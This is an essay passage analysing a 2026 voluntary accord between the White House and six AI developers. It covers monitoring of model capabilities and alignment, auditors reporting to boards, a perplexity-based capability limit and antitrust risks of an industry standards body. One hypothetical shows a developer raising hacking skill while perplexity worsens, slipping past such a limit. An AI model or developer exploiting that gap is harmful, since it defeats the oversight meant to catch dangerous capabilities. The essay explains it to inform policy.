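FINRA would be a very different organisation without the SEC, which can overrule it. Federal law also obliges brokers to deal with FINRA, whereas a developer that disliked a finding of the Standards Authority could leave. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so Meta, one of the largest developers, may never join.

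### What the six companies signed

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Some accounts call the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is the signed document's title according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The two names almost certainly refer to the same agreement, since the date, the signatories and the four commitments all match.

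Under the accord's commitments, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

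The Accord adds no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that misleads its customers.

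The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop anything |
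| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they are, and whether all six companies share them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | What happens if the meeting is late |

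A company could meet all of these dates without an auditor examining any model. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI's rapid development, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February 2027, so the task force may have to make its recommendations before it knows the auditors' findings.

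### Who reads the audit

Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies did not promise to show the findings to the government, the public or one another. The task force meets the companies, and officials could ask for the findings, but a company could decline without breaking the Accord. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, verifiers would have to send their reports to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time.

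Informing the directors could still help, because they can overrule a chief executive. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If an internal team had reported directly to independent directors, they might have considered those concerns.

The summaries that large developers already send California will also become more informative if the new teams assess the risks of internal use more often or more carefully. The federal officials who negotiated the Accord may not see any of this information.

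Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and having an intelligence official in charge does not make public scrutiny more likely. Representative Trahan had argued in August, in a comment quoted by Nolan, that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

For now, the Accord costs smaller developers nothing, because they didn't sign it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. But the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, and the internal team and the auditor together cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, they would take 4 per cent of the revenue of an entrant earning $50 million and 0.004 per cent of an incumbent's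 $50 billion. A start-up whose board consists of two founders and an investor would also have to find some independent directors.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Some developers want to slow frontier AI development as well as audit it. Amodei argued for this in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants worldwide coordination around a standards body that could slow or pause releases. If developers agreed on a limit to capability, they would need a way to measure it, and perplexity is one possible measure.

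Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (Models actually work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) If it gave the words that really came next probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.8. Lower perplexity indicates a more capable model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

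Perplexity would give a regulator an early and inexpensive signal. Developers can measure it throughout training, whether or not they intend to release the model, and can forecast it beforehand. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, led the 2020 study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its developer increases the computation, data and model size. A regulator could ask for a forecast before the run and compare it with the result. The comparison would have revealed the efficient training method that the imaginary Larch tested on a small model and that a compute threshold missed. A start-up could run the same measurement as Google for very little money.

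The test passage would have to be secret and new, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it almost perfectly. Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, so officials would have to convert the scores to a common unit before comparing them.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and a limit based on it could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. This can greatly improve the model's skills without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

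Suppose the agreed floor is 6 and Larch's model scores 6.2, within the limit. Larch then spends two months training it on hacking exercises. Its hacking success rate rises from 30 to 60 per cent, but its perplexity rises to 6.4 because the training has made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary prose. By the agreed measure, the model is now weaker. A regulator relying on that measure would miss the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview alarming, along with anything a model gains from tools or longer reasoning.

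Perplexity would therefore be a poor choice as the only limit, but it could still be useful as one of several measures developers report. Officials could treat a sudden fall in perplexity as a reason to look more closely, then use tests of hacking or biology to find out what the model can do. But once a limit depends on perplexity, developers have a reason to improve their models in ways that don't lower it.

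### Who writes the rules

The companies that would design these standards have a commercial interest in what the standards demand. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, among the competitors pushing back against the leading companies' calls for regulation. Cohere published its objection as *Who gets to define the rules for AI*. Who writes the standards can matter more than the fee. A standard might require, for example, a 40-person security team that the three founders of the Standards Authority already have. Even if each requirement were defensible on safety grounds, together they could still favor a company like Google.

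*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a different worry among critics, that a coordinated slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up. It isn't obvious that a slowdown would do this, because followers can catch up more easily if the leaders stop. If a follower is 12 months behind and only the leaders pause for six months, the gap shrinks to six months.

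If everyone pauses, the gap stays at 12 months and the follower may not survive the pause. Suppose it needs 12 months to finish a model it can sell and has enough cash for 15. A six-month pause would delay the model to month 18, three months after the money ran out, while the leaders kept selling their existing models. Even a pause limited to the leaders could help them, since each would save the cost of its next training run without fearing that another leader would overtake it. Unlike a pause for everyone, a capability limit would let followers keep working until they reached it. If developers could go beyond the limit by proving that their safeguards were adequate, a follower might have to prove this to a body run by the companies already beyond it.

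An agreement among competitors to hold back better products is also the sort of agreement American antitrust law exists to prevent. Courts generally accept industry standards, but they look at how the industry wrote them. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private electrical code that many states and cities adopt into law. Makers of steel conduit had recruited about 230 new members to the association that publishes the code to vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability. The three founders of the Standards Authority would run a similar risk if they used it to keep out a cheaper way of building models. Government supervision would reduce that risk, especially if Congress authorised it, so the founders may be giving up some protection by doing without supervision.

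Supporters of common standards have good answers to some of these objections. A body that checks every developer could create the trust that the two companies in the earlier game lacked. Most of the people who know how frontier models fail work for the companies that build them, and the government has struggled to keep its own experts. The head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, resigned in July after about three months. A respected standard might even help an unknown company, because customers could rely on the test instead of the developer's reputation. Hassabis would give independent members a majority on the board and reserve places for the open-source community.

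These are good reasons to let the leading companies supply testers and equipment, but the same companies don't have to set the pass mark. Nguyen and colleagues' plan to pay for the definitions with money from a neutral source answers most of Cohere's question. But finding that money would take time, and the three companies hoped to open their body within months.

### When joining stops being a choice

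The stockbrokers' case shows how a voluntary body can become compulsory. FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was formed under a 1938 law that let firms choose whether to join. But the law also let the association stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that didn't join had to buy securities at the price the public paid, which made it very hard to profit from reselling them. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public.

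AI developers could lose the choice in a similar way. Large customers might buy only from members, or insurers might charge outsiders more. Google, which rents computing power to other developers, could ask its customers to meet the standard. OpenAI's draft law would bar federal agencies from using frontier models without a recognised evaluation, which would have the same effect if the recognised evaluation were the Standards Authority's. Hassabis told Axios that being classed as a frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", and a bank could come to require that status of its suppliers.

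Suppose membership costs the entrant $10 million a year, and customers that insist on it account for $5 million of the entrant's $50 million revenue. The entrant can afford to stay out. If those customers account for $30 million, it has to join on whatever terms the members offer, although no law requires it to. Membership then works much like a licence, except that a private body grants it.

A developer that needs to be a member also needs a way to challenge a refusal. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker who wasn't a member, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, because nothing in its duty to regulate itself justified treating him that way. A start-up refused by the Standards Authority might win with the same argument,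 but the broker waited about four years for the ruling.
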